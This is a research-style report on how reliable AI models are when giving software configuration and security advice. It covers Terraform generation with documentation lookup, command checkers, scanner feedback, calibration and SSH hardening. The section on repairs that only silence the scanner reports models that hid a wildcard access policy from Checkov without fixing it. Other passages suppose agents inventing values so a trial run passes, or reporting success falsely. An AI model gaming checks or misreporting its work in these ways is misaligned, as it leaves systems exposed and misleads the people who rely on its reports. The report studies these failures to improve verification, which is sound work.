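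People may be more likely to publish the most natural-looking keys, which a newer model would also be more likely to invent on its own. To rule this out, the researcher could train two small models on the same data, but include the pages with the invented keys for only one of them. Varying the number of pages would also show how many copies it takes for a model to repeat a key, and whether correct documentation cancels them out. The researcher should keep the pages offline, since false settings on the public web could mislead users.

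## Do documentation lookup and automatic checks make the advice reliable?

Documentation lookup and automatic checks make the advice better, but they don't make it reliable. Lookup means fetching current documentation and giving it to the model before it answers. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) did this for Terraform in *IaC Generation with LLMs* and raised GPT-4o's success rate from 27.1% to 62.6%. The documentation removed most of the invented settings, but about a quarter of the valid files still did not match the request. Automatic checks catch many settings that don't exist, but a file can pass them and still leave a system exposed.

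### Giving a model the documentation

Nekrasov and colleagues had GPT-4o write a Terraform file for each of 457 requests for Amazon cloud infrastructure. Each file had to pass two tests. First, `terraform plan`, which works out what Terraform would build without building it, had to finish without an error. Then another program checked whether the planned infrastructure matched the request.

The simplest form of lookup works as follows:

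1. A program cuts the documentation into passages of up to 1,500 characters.
2. It converts each passage into a list of 768 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. It converts the user's request in the same way and finds the five closest passages.
4. It adds those passages to the prompt.

To compare a request a with a passage b, the program calculates

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

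which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

A second form of lookup used structured entries. The program noted which Terraform resources the five passages described, then looked up each resource in a database of its settings. The entry listed the required settings with their types, the names of the optional ones, and an example. Three extended versions added more detail:

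| What GPT-4o received | Valid files | Valid files that matched the request | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request only | 37.2% | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| Five passages | 70.2% | 74.8% | 52.5% |
| Structured entries | 80.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| Entries with the most relevant optional settings | 84.2% | 74.0% | 62.4% |
| The same, with descriptions rewritten by a model | 83.2% | 75.3% | 62.6% |
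| Entries that also covered linked resources | 80.3% | 75.2% | 60.4% |

Overall success is the product of the other two columns, so for the best version it is 83.2% × 75.3%, or about 62.6%. The paper's abstract gives 75.3% as the share of files that were valid, but the results show that it is the share of valid files that matched the request.

Nearly all of the improvement came from an increase in valid files. The plain passages may also have helped GPT-4o understand requests. It wrote a valid file both with and without the passages for 134 requests, and significantly more of those files matched the request when it had the passages. The structured entries had no such effect.

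The test's database covered only the 199 resource types in the benchmark, which made lookup easier than in everyday use. Amazon's full Terraform documentation covers many more, so a program that searches all of it has more chances to fetch the wrong page. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and a newer model would probably start from a higher rate and gain less.

### The errors that remained

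Without documentation, GPT-4o's files produced 774 errors. Terraform did not recognise 326 arguments (individual settings), 104 blocks of settings and 44 resource types. Another 204 errors were omissions, mostly of required settings.

Nekrasov and colleagues then searched the release notes of the Terraform plugin for Amazon to check whether the unrecognised names had ever been valid. Only 19 of the 474 were listed as deprecated, which suggests that about 96% were invented. The true share may be lower, because the search counted a name as outdated only if its entry contained the word "deprecated", and because Terraform gives the same error for a real argument in the wrong block. Even so, invented names were clearly a much bigger cause of rejected files than outdated ones.

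Among the valid files that did not match the request, 10 of the 42 errors involved an outdated resource type that Terraform still accepted.

With structured entries, invalid or invented items fell from 502 to 61, and omissions fell from 204 to 39. Many of the remaining errors came from the lookup. In ten failed files the researchers inspected, 70% of the invalid items belonged to resources that the lookup had not found.

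The basic entries also gave too little detail about optional settings. In one case, GPT-4o correctly added the optional block `secondary_artifacts` but left out `artifact_identifier`, which the block requires. The entry named the block but didn't list its contents. This is a serious gap for security advice, because many protective settings are optional. Adding the most relevant optional settings to the entries reduced omissions further, from 39 to 31.

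More documentation did not always help. Including documentation for linked resources increased the average prompt to 3,517 tokens, compared with about 2,400 for the two best versions. This version solved some complex requests that the others failed, but on simple requests it led GPT-4o to add unnecessary parts, some of which caused errors.

Code that doesn't match the request is harder to fix with documentation. One request was for a serverless cluster in MSK, Amazon's service for streaming data. Without lookup, GPT-4o wrote `aws_msk_cluster`, which creates an ordinary cluster, instead of `aws_msk_serverless_cluster`. Both names are real, so a list of valid names would not reveal the mistake. The study did not test whether any of the infrastructure was secure.

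### Why a link may not be enough

In the password study by Vaidya and colleagues, providing documentation reduced the average number of invented keys for GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek and Llama 3, but increased it for o3-mini, Gemini and Cohere. Cohere's model produced the most invented keys without documentation, and considerably more with it.

Only o3-mini set more of the real keys correctly when it had the documentation. It also invented more keys, but the accuracy score ignores invented keys. The other models did no better or did worse with the documentation.

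It isn't clear whether any of these models received the text of the manual. Vaidya and colleagues write that they supplied a link to it and did not use retrieval, but they also describe this as embedding the documentation in the prompt. A link gives a model without web access almost no information, since the address of the pwquality.conf manual doesn't list the file's keys. The results may therefore show the effect of mentioning a manual rather than providing its text. In the Terraform study, the text was certainly in the prompt.

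Web access doesn't make the advice more reliable if the model doesn't use it. In the PyTorch test by Cipollone and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a search tool but never ran a search. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that whether a coding assistant finds the correct address of a code repository depends partly on how it verifies the address. A product that relies on lookup should therefore run it automatically for questions about settings, or at least record whether the model opened the documentation page.

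### When the documentation is out of date

Lookup can make an answer worse if it fetches the wrong version of the documentation. Suppose a model knows the current default for difok, but its search returns Debian's manual from 2011, which gives the old default of 5. The model may then tell the user that the default is strict enough and that difok can be left out. The answer has an official manual to support it, so the user has less reason to doubt it.

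Models usually follow the text they receive. When Ashik and colleagues supplied full documentation for a changed function, about 93% of the answers used the change at least in part. They did not test false or outdated documentation, but a model that follows correct documentation so often would probably follow outdated documentation too.

A documentation database can fall behind quickly. Nekrasov and colleagues built theirs from version 5.90.0 of the Terraform plugin for Amazon. When Vargas and colleagues tested newer models in May 2026, their files did not fix an exact version, and 82% of the recorded runs downloaded version 6.44.0. A database still at 5.90.0 would have described the wrong major version for most of those files. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) points out that a change to one field between versions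 can break an otherwise good example.

Even a benchmark's own solutions can go out of date. When Nekrasov and colleagues ran the original solutions for their 458 tasks, only 59% passed `terraform plan`. They had to fix deprecated settings, syntax errors and missing files before they could use the benchmark.

Dates and version numbers help if the model receives them with the text. In Gracia's test of corrected legal texts, models were much better at choosing the right passage when labels dated each passage and identified the correction. A lookup program for settings could similarly give the model the version each page describes and the version the user has installed.

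The best source for the second is the user's own machine. Most Linux tools come with a manual page, which usually matches the installed release. For Terraform, Nekrasov and colleagues used tfschema to extract the list of valid settings directly from the plugin, because the web documentation was too inconsistent for a program to parse reliably.

Documentation for the right version can still be wrong. Red Hat's was wrong about the spaces around an equals sign. Testing the password rules revealed the error, which reading alone could not have done.

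### What each check can prove

Automatic checks range from reading a command's punctuation to trying to break into the finished system. Each one leaves a different kind of error undetected:

| Check | Example | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | `bash -n` reads a shell command without running it | That the settings exist |
| Existence | A program looks for each flag in the tool's help text | That the settings do what the user wants |
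| Trial run | `terraform plan` lists the changes Terraform would make | That the changes match the request |
| Effective configuration | `sshd -T` prints the settings in force | That those settings are safe |
| Security rules | Checkov compares a file with its rules | That there is no danger outside the rules |
| Observed behaviour | A user tries to set a password that is too short | That the system blocks attempts nobody made |

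### Syntax and existence

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests a program that checks shell commands before an agent runs them. The program first checks the syntax with `bash -n`, then confirms that the named tool is installed, and finally looks for each flag in the tool's help text and manual page. Once it has read a tool's help text, it checks a typical command in less than three milliseconds.

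The test had 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Of these, 1,986 were valid examples from tldr, a volunteer-maintained collection of sample commands. Althoubi made the rest by adding one of four errors to valid commands, with equal numbers of each: a non-existent program, broken syntax, an invalid long flag such as `--silence`, or an invalid short flag such as `-q`.

The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. It found every syntax error and non-existent program but only 91.6% of the invalid flags. The overall rate is the average of the four equal groups:

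(100% + 100% + 91.6% + 91.6%) / 4 = 95.8%

The result depends on the mix of errors. In the study of Kali Linux commands, models often chose the right tool but got its flags wrong. For errors like those, 91.6% is a better estimate, but it may still be optimistic because Althoubi defined an invalid flag as one missing from the help text and manual page, the same sources the checker reads.

In every false alarm, the checker had failed to find a real flag. For example, the text search tool `grep` accepts the British spelling `--colour`, but a program that reads the help text may pick up only `--color`. A cautious agent might respond by removing a flag that the user needs.

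A false alarm rate of 10% is a bigger problem when most commands are valid. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 commands, of which 50 are invalid. The checker would catch about 48 of them but also flag 95 of the 950 valid commands, so about two out of three warnings would be wrong. In Althoubi's test, only 2.5% of the warnings were wrong, because four out of five commands were invalid.

Checks for bad syntax and missing programs caused no false alarms in the test, so Althoubi recommends blocking a command only for those errors and giving a warning for a doubtful flag. Ignoring flags with one dash and several letters cut the false alarm rate to 7.0% without missing any more errors. However, none of the damaged commands contained an invalid flag of that kind, so the test can't show that ignoring such flags is safe.

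Althoubi's study doesn't measure how often models make mistakes, because Althoubi created the invalid commands. The only model output was 42 commands from an unrecorded version of Claude, and all were valid, so the share of real model errors that the checker would catch is still unknown.

For configuration files, a schema can serve the same purpose as the help text. Khan and colleagues went further by applying the schema while the model writes. Their system restricts the output to Terraform's grammar and the fields each resource accepts, so the model can't invent fields. The model could still choose a valid but insecure value.

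### Trial runs

Khan and colleagues also give the model the results of trial runs so that it can repair its file. Their system divides the work among eight roles, including one that writes the file, one that checks it against security policies and one that tests it in an isolated environment. GPT-5's score on IaC-Eval, the benchmark that Nekrasov and colleagues adapted, rose from 54.90 with lookup to 74.02 with the full system.

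With the restrictions on the model's output removed, the system scored 64.89. Without feedback from trial runs, it scored 56.93, only slightly better than with lookup alone. An error message from the actual program therefore seems especially valuable, perhaps because it identifies the fault in that particular file, while documentation covers everything the file might contain.

A trial run can fail even when the advice is sound. Vargas and colleagues did a trial run with `terraform plan` on every file that had passed Terraform's simpler `validate` check. It succeeded for 88.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's files, 75.6% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 73.1% of GPT-5.4's. But across all seven models, 346 of the 413 failures occurred because a required variable had no value. A variable might hold the name of a storage bucket, which the user would have to choose anyway. An agent that treats the missing value as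 a fault might make up a name to make the trial run succeed.

### Effective configuration

The effective configuration is what a program enforces after it has read all its files, applied its defaults and resolved conflicts. Checking it can reveal a valid line that has no effect, such as a second `PasswordAuthentication` line in an OpenSSH file, or a correct setting that an agent has put in the wrong place.

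Misplaced edits can be very common when an agent identifies the text to change by line number. Althoubi applied 640 edits to 224 Python files after slightly altering them, as might happen if someone else changed a file while the agent was working. When the text had moved by one line, 99.1% of the edits that used line numbers damaged the file without producing an error. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace always either worked or failed with an error. The study didn't include configuration files, but an agent that uses line numbers could overwrite a login rule in the same way.

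Access to a cloud account is harder to check because several policies can apply to the same person. A file may correctly limit one policy while another still grants full access. A program has to combine the policies to work out each person's effective permissions. No one seems to have measured how many errors in models' advice such a check would catch.

### Repairs after a security scan

Scanners can also help models correct their own files. Vargas and colleagues gave each model the Checkov and Trivy reports on its first attempts, most of which had failed one or both scanners. The model then rewrote each file once.

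| Model | Passed Trivy, before and after | Passed Checkov, before and after | Files counted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.7%, 61.4% | 0.5%, 2.8% | 435, 355 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.8%, 49.7% | 8.5%, 20.8% | 410, 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9%, 39.0% | 0.5%, 10.0% | 401, 341 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 0.5%, 42.1% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 397, 171 |

The percentages cannot be compared directly because the first group includes every valid file, while the second leaves out files that had already passed both scanners and so needed no repair.

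Vargas and colleagues use this to explain the lower Trivy rates for Claude and Gemini, whose second groups were smaller by 64 and 60 files. But they also report that only 35 of Claude's files and 2 of Gemini's passed Checkov at first, so no more than that can have passed both scanners. Most of the missing files must have dropped out for another reason, probably because the rewritten version was no longer valid Terraform.

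GPT-5.4's improvement is still large after allowing for the missing files. About 218 of its rewritten files passed Trivy, which is 50% of the original 435 even if every missing file counts as a failure. For Claude, adding back all 35 files that could have passed both scanners raises the later rate to about 54%, still slightly below the first result. One round of feedback therefore helped GPT-5.4 a great deal with Trivy but apparently did not help Claude or Gemini.

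For GPT-5.4, Checkov results improved less than Trivy results, and Checkov's requirements may be harder to meet in one revision. Many Checkov findings require adding new resources, such as encryption keys or logs, while a Trivy finding often concerns one setting in one resource.

### Repairs that only silence the scanner

A model can remove a warning without fixing the problem that caused it. Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026), in *TerraProbe*, looked for such repairs in 96 Terraform files. They added a defect to 28 of the files and took the other 68 from public GitHub projects. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each received a file with one Checkov warning and was asked to make the smallest change that would fix it. The prompt named the rule but did not explain the danger.

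Gemini's repairs removed the targeted finding in 83.3% of cases, but only 10.4% of the repaired files had no Checkov findings, and only 39.6% passed `terraform plan`. A company that accepted every repair that removed the original warning would therefore accept many files that Terraform could not use without further changes.

Human reviewers then examined repairs for which they could compare Terraform's plans before and after the change. They reviewed 14 GitHub files for each model and judged that the repair had silenced the scanner without solving the problem in 10 of the files for Gemini (71.4%), 9 for GPT-4o (64.3%) and 8 for Claude (57.1%). They found no such repairs in the 23 files with planted defects. Alsaid and colleagues call these repairs "deceptive fixes", but found no evidence that a model was trying to deceive anyone.

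In a typical case, an access policy allowed actions on every resource in the account, which Amazon's policy language writes as `"Resource": "*"`. The model split the policy into two statements. One named a specific resource, and the other kept the asterisk in a place that, according to the paper, the scanner Checkov did not check. Checkov no longer reported the problem, but the policy still gave access to every resource.

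The percentages are uncertain. With only 14 files, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's rate of deceptive fixes runs from 45% to 88%. Reviewers also never saw most of the GitHub files, because Terraform could not plan them in the test environment. After the researchers supplied supporting files, they could compare 45 of the 68 files instead of 14. They report on 31 files from this rerun and found no deceptive fixes. If these are the 31 additional files, as the totals suggest, Gemini's overall rate was 10 out of 45, or 22%.

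It is also unclear what the scanner had reported. Nine of Gemini's ten cases involved Checkov rule CKV2_AWS_11, which Alsaid and colleagues describe as a rule against asterisks in access policies. Vargas and colleagues instead list it as a rule about flow logs, which record the traffic on a private cloud network. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* documents a similarly numbered rule, APPSEC2_AWS_11, that also concerns flow logs.

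If CKV2_AWS_11 is about flow logs, the nine cases can't be what the paper describes. A model may have fixed the missing logs correctly and left the access policy alone because nobody asked about it. Comparing the original files with the scanner's reports would show whether this happened. Until someone does that, the study is better evidence that a configuration can be insecure without triggering a warning than of how often models exploit a gap in a rule.

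The proposed remedies don't depend on the exact rate. Alsaid and colleagues recommend scanning the whole file again, comparing the plans, and using a program to calculate the effective permissions before and after the repair. They also suggest flagging any repair that introduces a new finding. Nine of Gemini's ten deceptive fixes introduced one, but so did 10 of the 23 good repairs to the files with planted defects, so this test alone would also flag many good repairs.

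Telling the model what the rule is for may also help. A prompt could ask it to make sure that no policy gives access to every resource, instead of asking it to clear CKV2_AWS_11. The researchers did not test this but suggest it as the next experiment.

### Observed behaviour

The most direct way to check a setting is to try what it should prevent. Palmer did this with Lovable-built sites by requesting private data as a stranger would. Such a test can expose an access rule that exists but lets everyone in, which Lovable's own scan would have missed.

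Testing a password policy only once can be misleading. Vaidya and colleagues found that when `minlen` has an invalid value, the password module refuses only the first password change, then falls back on its weaker defaults. Someone who tried one short password would see it refused and could reasonably conclude that the policy worked.

A better test of a fourteen-character minimum is to try an otherwise acceptable thirteen-character password twice, then a fourteen-character one. The system should refuse the shorter password both times and accept the longer one. If it accepts the shorter password on the second attempt, the policy is not in force. The tester should use an ordinary user account, because an administrator can normally set a weak password despite the warning. This test covers only the length rule. To test `difok`, the tester would have to try a new password that is almost the same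 as the old one.

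## How should a model express uncertainty about a tool that changes quickly?

A useful answer states the software version it assumes, identifies the doubtful part of the advice, and gives a command to check it. A general reminder to consult the documentation does none of this. The argument for this approach is based mostly on tests in which models gave false answers without a warning, and on reports of settings that looked correct but failed on real servers.

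### Calibration

*Calibration* is the match between how sure a model says it is and how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about configuration keys and states its confidence each time:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

The model is well calibrated when it claims 60% confidence, but overconfident by 15 points when it claims 90%. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives more weight to the larger group:

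(60/100) × |0.90 − 0.75| + (40/100) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09

A model can have a calibration error of 0 and still give confidence levels that don't help the user. This model got 69 of the 100 questions right. If it had attached "69% sure" to every answer, its calibration error would be 0, but the user couldn't tell which answers to check. Confidence levels help only if they are usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

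A model can become overconfident about a tool that changes after the model's training cutoff. Suppose a model is right about 95% of a tool's settings at its cutoff and its stated confidence is 95%. If the developers then change a tenth of those settings, the model is right about 0.95 × 0.9, or roughly 86%, but its stated confidence is still 95%. Its training data doesn't show which settings have changed, but it could still lower its confidence for a tool that has changed often in the past, especially if its cutoff was long ago.

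### Do models detect their own errors?

The most direct recent evidence comes from Dasu and colleagues' test of impossible programming requests. They recorded whether each invented answer came with a warning, but they didn't ask for confidence levels, so the test doesn't measure calibration. In 66% of the inventions, the model presented its code as correct. In 19%, it warned that what it was asked for might not exist or might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. In 13%, it solved a different problem without saying so.

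Since 54% of all responses contained an invention, about 36% of all responses contained one without a warning, and about 10% contained one with a warning. These two shares are rough because the automatic grader was less reliable on this point.

The models rarely made the opposite mistake, refusing only 1 of 1,547 requests that could be met. If 50 of every 1,000 requests named something that does not exist, a typical model would refuse about 16 of those 50 and fewer than one of the other 950, at the rates in this test. So a refusal from one of these models is strong evidence of a problem with the request, and the models could refuse more often before users had much reason to complain.

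Longer reasoning did not reliably help. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, which reasons before it answers, invented content for 68% of the impossible requests. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which is the same size but doesn't reason first, did so for 37%. MiniMax-M3 invented content least often, but on 28 of 361 requests its reasoning reached the limit of 16,384 tokens before it answered. Eight of those 28 requests were possible to meet. With a limit eight times as high, it still didn't answer five of the 28.

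Asking a second model may not help either. The request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while the model explained 15%. For 33 requests, at least 16 of the 17 models invented content, so agreement between two models on those requests would have been falsely reassuring.

All 17 models were open-weight, and each answered every request only once. The best closed models may do better. When Mukherjee asked ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 about hardening, they rarely gave wrong answers without expressing doubt.

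Models may also have more information about their own reliability than they express. If they write only the parameters they are most confident about, as Cipollone and colleagues suggest, the code doesn't show that they chose parameters this way.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes a commitment that people should have "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information" from the models in products such as ChatGPT. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in an earlier version, from February 2025, including "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate".

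Both of these rules are guidelines, the document's lowest level of authority. The rules against lying and factual errors rank higher. According to OpenAI's October 2025 version, customisation of its consumer products should never override principles above the guideline level, which leaves room for customisation to override guidelines. A user who asks for code without commentary could therefore lose the one sentence that names the version the code was written for.

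In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec as a whole. They wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 of its requirements and had GPT-5 Thinking grade each reply from 1 to 7, counting only a 6 or 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

These scores show little about uncertainty in particular. The tests average fewer than three conversations per requirement and cover simple everyday situations, without agents or trick questions. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

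A model can also get a high overall score and still guess often. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 rarely declined to answer despite making many errors. Both results can hold because SimpleQA's only categories are right, wrong and no answer, with none for a wrong answer that comes with a suitable warning. But a policy of expressing uncertainty has not stopped models from answering when they should abstain, which fits the argument that grading rewards guessing.

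### Ways to convey doubt

The simplest proposal is for the model to state a confidence level. A number lets a user weigh the risk of an error against the effort of checking, and a program can act on it, for example by requiring human approval below 95%. The number is useful only if it is well calibrated for the version of the tool the user has. A single number for a whole answer also doesn't show which line is doubtful.

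If a model names the version its answer assumes, the user can catch a mistake the model didn't notice, which a confidence level doesn't allow. If an answer is for OpenSSH 9 and the server runs version 8, the user can see the mismatch. According to OpenBSD's manual, `sshd -V` prints the version on a recent server. But version numbers can be too coarse. Red Hat's whitespace bug, for instance, depended on the exact package revision.

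Looking up the documentation and citing it has the best measured effect on accuracy, as the Terraform results showed, and a link lets the user check the advice. But a model can invent a citation. When Dasu and colleagues asked gpt-oss 120B for code that relied on a guarantee Intel's processors do not give, it supported the code with a made-up quotation from Intel's manual. A citation is much more trustworthy if the program that fetched the page, rather than the model, inserts the link and the quoted text.

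A model can also supply a command that checks the result, so that the user relies on the server's own output instead of the model's memory. If the check is right, the user can find the mistake even when the model is badly wrong about a setting. But a check can prove less than the user thinks. For example, `sshd -t` confirms that a configuration file is valid, but a model might offer it as proof that password login is off.

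Declining to answer makes most sense when the model can't find the setting the user named. But a full refusal wastes the user's time and may send them to an outdated tutorial, so a partial refusal is often better. For the fictional Rust flag `-Zsecure-runtime`, a model could reply, "I don't know of that flag. Where did you see it?" and then list real compiler options that serve the same purpose.

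One reason not to put a warning on every answer is that it doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. Suppose 10% of a model's answers about settings are wrong. If it adds the same warning to every answer, an answer with a warning still has a 10% chance of being wrong. Suppose it instead warns about 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 60 wrong ones and 45 right ones carry a warning, so 57% of the answers with a warning are wrong. Of the 895 without one, 40 are wrong, or about 4%.

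People may also go ahead despite their doubts, like the participant who opened firewall ports in the Windows experiment by Lit and colleagues. A simple check might have changed that outcome even if a stronger warning did not. The experiment did not compare wordings. To test this directly, researchers could give people the same faulty setting with no warning, a general warning, a specific warning or a checking command, and count how many in each group leave the fault in place.

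A written warning has even less effect when an agent applies the setting, because no one may read it in time. Dasu and colleagues suggest that a tool could withhold code whenever the model has expressed doubt, or have the model judge whether the request is possible before it writes the code. Withholding code would have stopped at most the 10% of responses that were invented but carried a warning, and would have missed the 36% that were invented and carried none.

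Asking first has some indirect support. Models invented less when a request sounded like a question than when it sounded like routine work. But each request had only one wording, so the difference may partly reflect the requests themselves.

### Four claims in one line of advice

A recommended setting makes at least four claims, and a model can be sure of one while being unsure of another:

- The setting exists.
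- It exists in the user's version.
- It does what the answer says.
- It is enough to achieve the user's goal.

Suppose a model is 99% sure that a keyword exists. If it exists, there is a 90% chance that the user's version has it. If so, there is an 80% chance that it takes effect as described, and if it does, a 70% chance that nothing else is needed. The chance that the user ends up protected is

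0.99 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 0.50

A model that reports "99% sure" is then accurate about the keyword but misleads the user about the result. The user asked for protection, so they need the last figure. Splitting the estimate into four parts also shows where a check would help most. In this example, rechecking the list of keywords would gain almost nothing, while testing the finished system could reveal a fault that has an even chance of being there.

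### Turning off SSH password login

Suppose a user wants people to log in to a server only with cryptographic keys, so that nobody can get in by guessing a password. A poor answer, made up for this example, might be:

> Add `PasswordAuthentication no` to the end of `/etc/ssh/sshd_config` and restart the SSH service. Settings may vary between versions, so please consult the official documentation.

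The keyword is real and current, and its value is correct. But the server may still accept passwords, and the warning at the end doesn't indicate why.

One possible reason is a setting in another file. The Ubuntu bug report *cloud-init enables ssh password auth in an unexpected config file*, on Launchpad, describes servers installed from the Ubuntu Server 24.04 disc image that have an extra file, `/etc/ssh/sshd_config.d/50-cloud-init.conf`, containing the line `PasswordAuthentication yes`. The installer allows passwords by default, and cloud-init, a program that sets up new machines, writes that setting to the file.

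OpenSSH reads this file before the user's line, so the `yes` takes precedence. The person who reported the problem noted that most administrators expect to turn off passwords in the main file.

A model can't tell what the extra file contains from its name. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.2, a file with the same name can contain `PasswordAuthentication no`, according to Red Hat's *50-cloud-init.conf keeps getting recreated and disable SSH password authentication*. Deleting the file may not be a lasting solution, since the title suggests that it gets recreated.

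Another reason is that OpenSSH has a second way to ask for a password. In *keyboard-interactive* login, the server sends the user one or more questions, which can include "Password:". The June 2026 version of OpenSSH's *sshd_config* manual page says that with PAM this "usually serves an equivalent role to password authentication". Keyboard-interactive login has its own keyword, KbdInteractiveAuthentication, which defaults to "yes". So if the server uses PAM, users may still be able to log in with a password after only PasswordAuthentication is turned off.

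The keyword for turning off this second method has also changed. Administrators usually used ChallengeResponseAuthentication until OpenSSH's *release 8.7* (2021) replaced it with KbdInteractiveAuthentication and kept the old name as a deprecated alias. According to the release notes, earlier versions had treated the two names as "somewhat but not entirely equivalent".

That small difference still matters on older servers. Gabriel (2026), in *KbdInteractiveAuthentication Config OpenSSH-8.0p1-27.el8_10*, describes a machine running AlmaLinux 8.10 with OpenSSH 8.0. Its configuration file contained `PasswordAuthentication no` and `KbdInteractiveAuthentication no`, but `sshd -T` showed that keyboard-interactive login was still on. Gabriel had to add `ChallengeResponseAuthentication no` to turn it off. On AlmaLinux 9 and 10, which have later versions of OpenSSH, the new name worked.

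This is one user's report, but it includes the configuration and the output. It is also an exception to the usual advice about old names, because the current name failed without an error on Gabriel's server, while the deprecated one works there and on newer servers. A model using only the latest manual would have given the wrong line with justified confidence.

The new name also broke scripts that edit the file. Arch Linux's package script searched the default configuration for the old keyword to turn the option off. After the change, it no longer found the line and left the option on, according to DDoSolitary (2021), in *[openssh] ChallengeResponseAuthentication deprecated*. FreeBSD had to correct one of its scripts for the same reason, according to Johnston (2022), in *release*. An agent that searches for a line and replaces it could make the same mistake and report success.

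A better answer takes all this into account:

> These steps assume OpenSSH on Linux. Before you start, make sure you can log in with a key. Keep your current session open until the end. Don't use these lines if your logins also ask for a one-time code, because they could lock you out.
>
> 1. Put these lines at the top of `/etc/ssh/sshd_config`, above any `Include` line:
>
> ```
> PasswordAuthentication no
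> KbdInteractiveAuthentication no
> ChallengeResponseAuthentication no
> ```
>
> The last line is the old name for the one above it. Some versions before 8.7 need it, and later versions accept it.
>
> 2. Run `sudo sshd -t`. If it reports an error, fix the file before you continue.
> 3. Run `sudo sshd -T | grep -Ei 'passwordauth|kbdinteractive'`. Both values should be `no`.
> 4. Reload the SSH service, then check that you can log in with your key in a new terminal.
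> 5. Run `ssh -o PubkeyAuthentication=no you@server`. The server should refuse you without asking for a password.
>
> A `Match` block in your configuration can turn passwords back on for some users. If you have one, check one of those users with `sudo sshd -T -C user=NAME,host=HOST,addr=ADDRESS`.

The answer contains no general warning and no percentage. It puts the lines at the top because OpenSSH uses the first value it reads for a setting, so the extra cloud-init file can't override them. It includes both names for the second method so that the model doesn't have to ask which version the user has. It warns about one-time codes because, according to OpenSSH, a server can require a key followed by keyboard-interactive login, and turning off the second step on such a server would lock everyone out.

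Each command supports a different claim:

| Command | What it can confirm |
|---|---|
| `sshd -t` | The installed version accepts the keywords. |
| `sshd -T` | The files on disk produce the intended values. |
| `sshd -T -C ...` | The values also hold for a particular user and address. |
| A login attempt without a key | The running server refuses this user's password. |

The login attempt is necessary because `sshd -T` reads the files on disk. A running server keeps its old settings until it rereads those files, so `-T` can print `no` while the server still accepts passwords. Without the `-C` option, `-T` also ignores `Match` blocks, which apply different settings to particular users or addresses.

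Even experts can name the wrong check. In the discussion of the Ubuntu problem, one developer recommended `ssh -G` as more robust than `sshd -T`. But `ssh` is the program people use to connect to a server, and its `-G` option prints that program's settings, so someone who copied the command would see plausible output about the wrong program. OpenBSD's manual does list a `-G` option for `sshd`, which prints the server's configuration without the additional tests.

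The better answer is much longer than the poor one, and some users will skip the last steps. An agent with access to the server could run most of those steps itself and give a shorter report, such as "Password login is off for the account alice. I checked the configuration on OpenSSH 9.6 and the server refused a login without a key. I did not check other accounts." This report also conveys uncertainty by separating what the agent tested from what it did not.

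### When a check is worth its cost

Checks take time, and not every setting deserves one. A simple rule is to make the check if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the setting is wrong, d is the share of such errors that the check would catch, L is the average cost of an error that nobody catches, and c is the cost of the check.

Take the SSH example with some made-up numbers. Suppose that 2% of servers with password login left on by mistake suffer a break-in, and that a break-in takes 100 hours to clean up. The average cost of a missed error is then 0.02 × 6,000 minutes, or 120 minutes. If there is a 10% chance that passwords still work, and `sshd -T` catches 90% of such errors, the check saves an average of

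0.10 × 0.90 × 120 = 10.8 minutes

The check takes about one minute. Dividing that time by d × L gives the break-even chance of error, which is 1/108, or about 0.9%. The check is therefore worthwhile unless the advice has more than a 99% chance of working.

PrintMotd, another OpenSSH setting, controls whether the server shows a message of the day when someone logs in. If a mistake there wastes two minutes, the break-even chance is 1/(0.9 × 2), or about 56%. A user might as well just try the setting.

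The estimate of L is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody knows the chance of a break-in on a particular server. But even a large mistake in L often doesn't change the decision. If the true loss from a missed SSH error were only 12 minutes, a tenth of the estimate, the check would still save 1.08 minutes on average, slightly more time than it takes.

The value of d, the chance that a check detects the error, depends on the kind of error. For the Ubuntu problem, `sshd -t` has a d of zero because both files are valid. Running it would not reduce the risk, no matter how little effort it takes or how much damage a break-in would do. A model that recommends a check should therefore choose one that can detect the most likely error.

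Under this rule, poor calibration can lead a user to skip a useful check. Suppose a model attaches 99.5% confidence to its SSH advice, but advice given with that confidence is right only 95% of the time. A user who trusts the 99.5% figure expects the check to save 0.005 × 108, or about half a minute, and skips it. The check would actually save 0.05 × 108, or 5.4 minutes, on average.

An agent might run the same check in one second, which would lower the break-even chance of error to about 0.015%, or one in 6,500. None of the studies of configuration advice found an error rate nearly that low, so an agent that can run a safe, relevant check on a security setting should always run it, however confident the model is.
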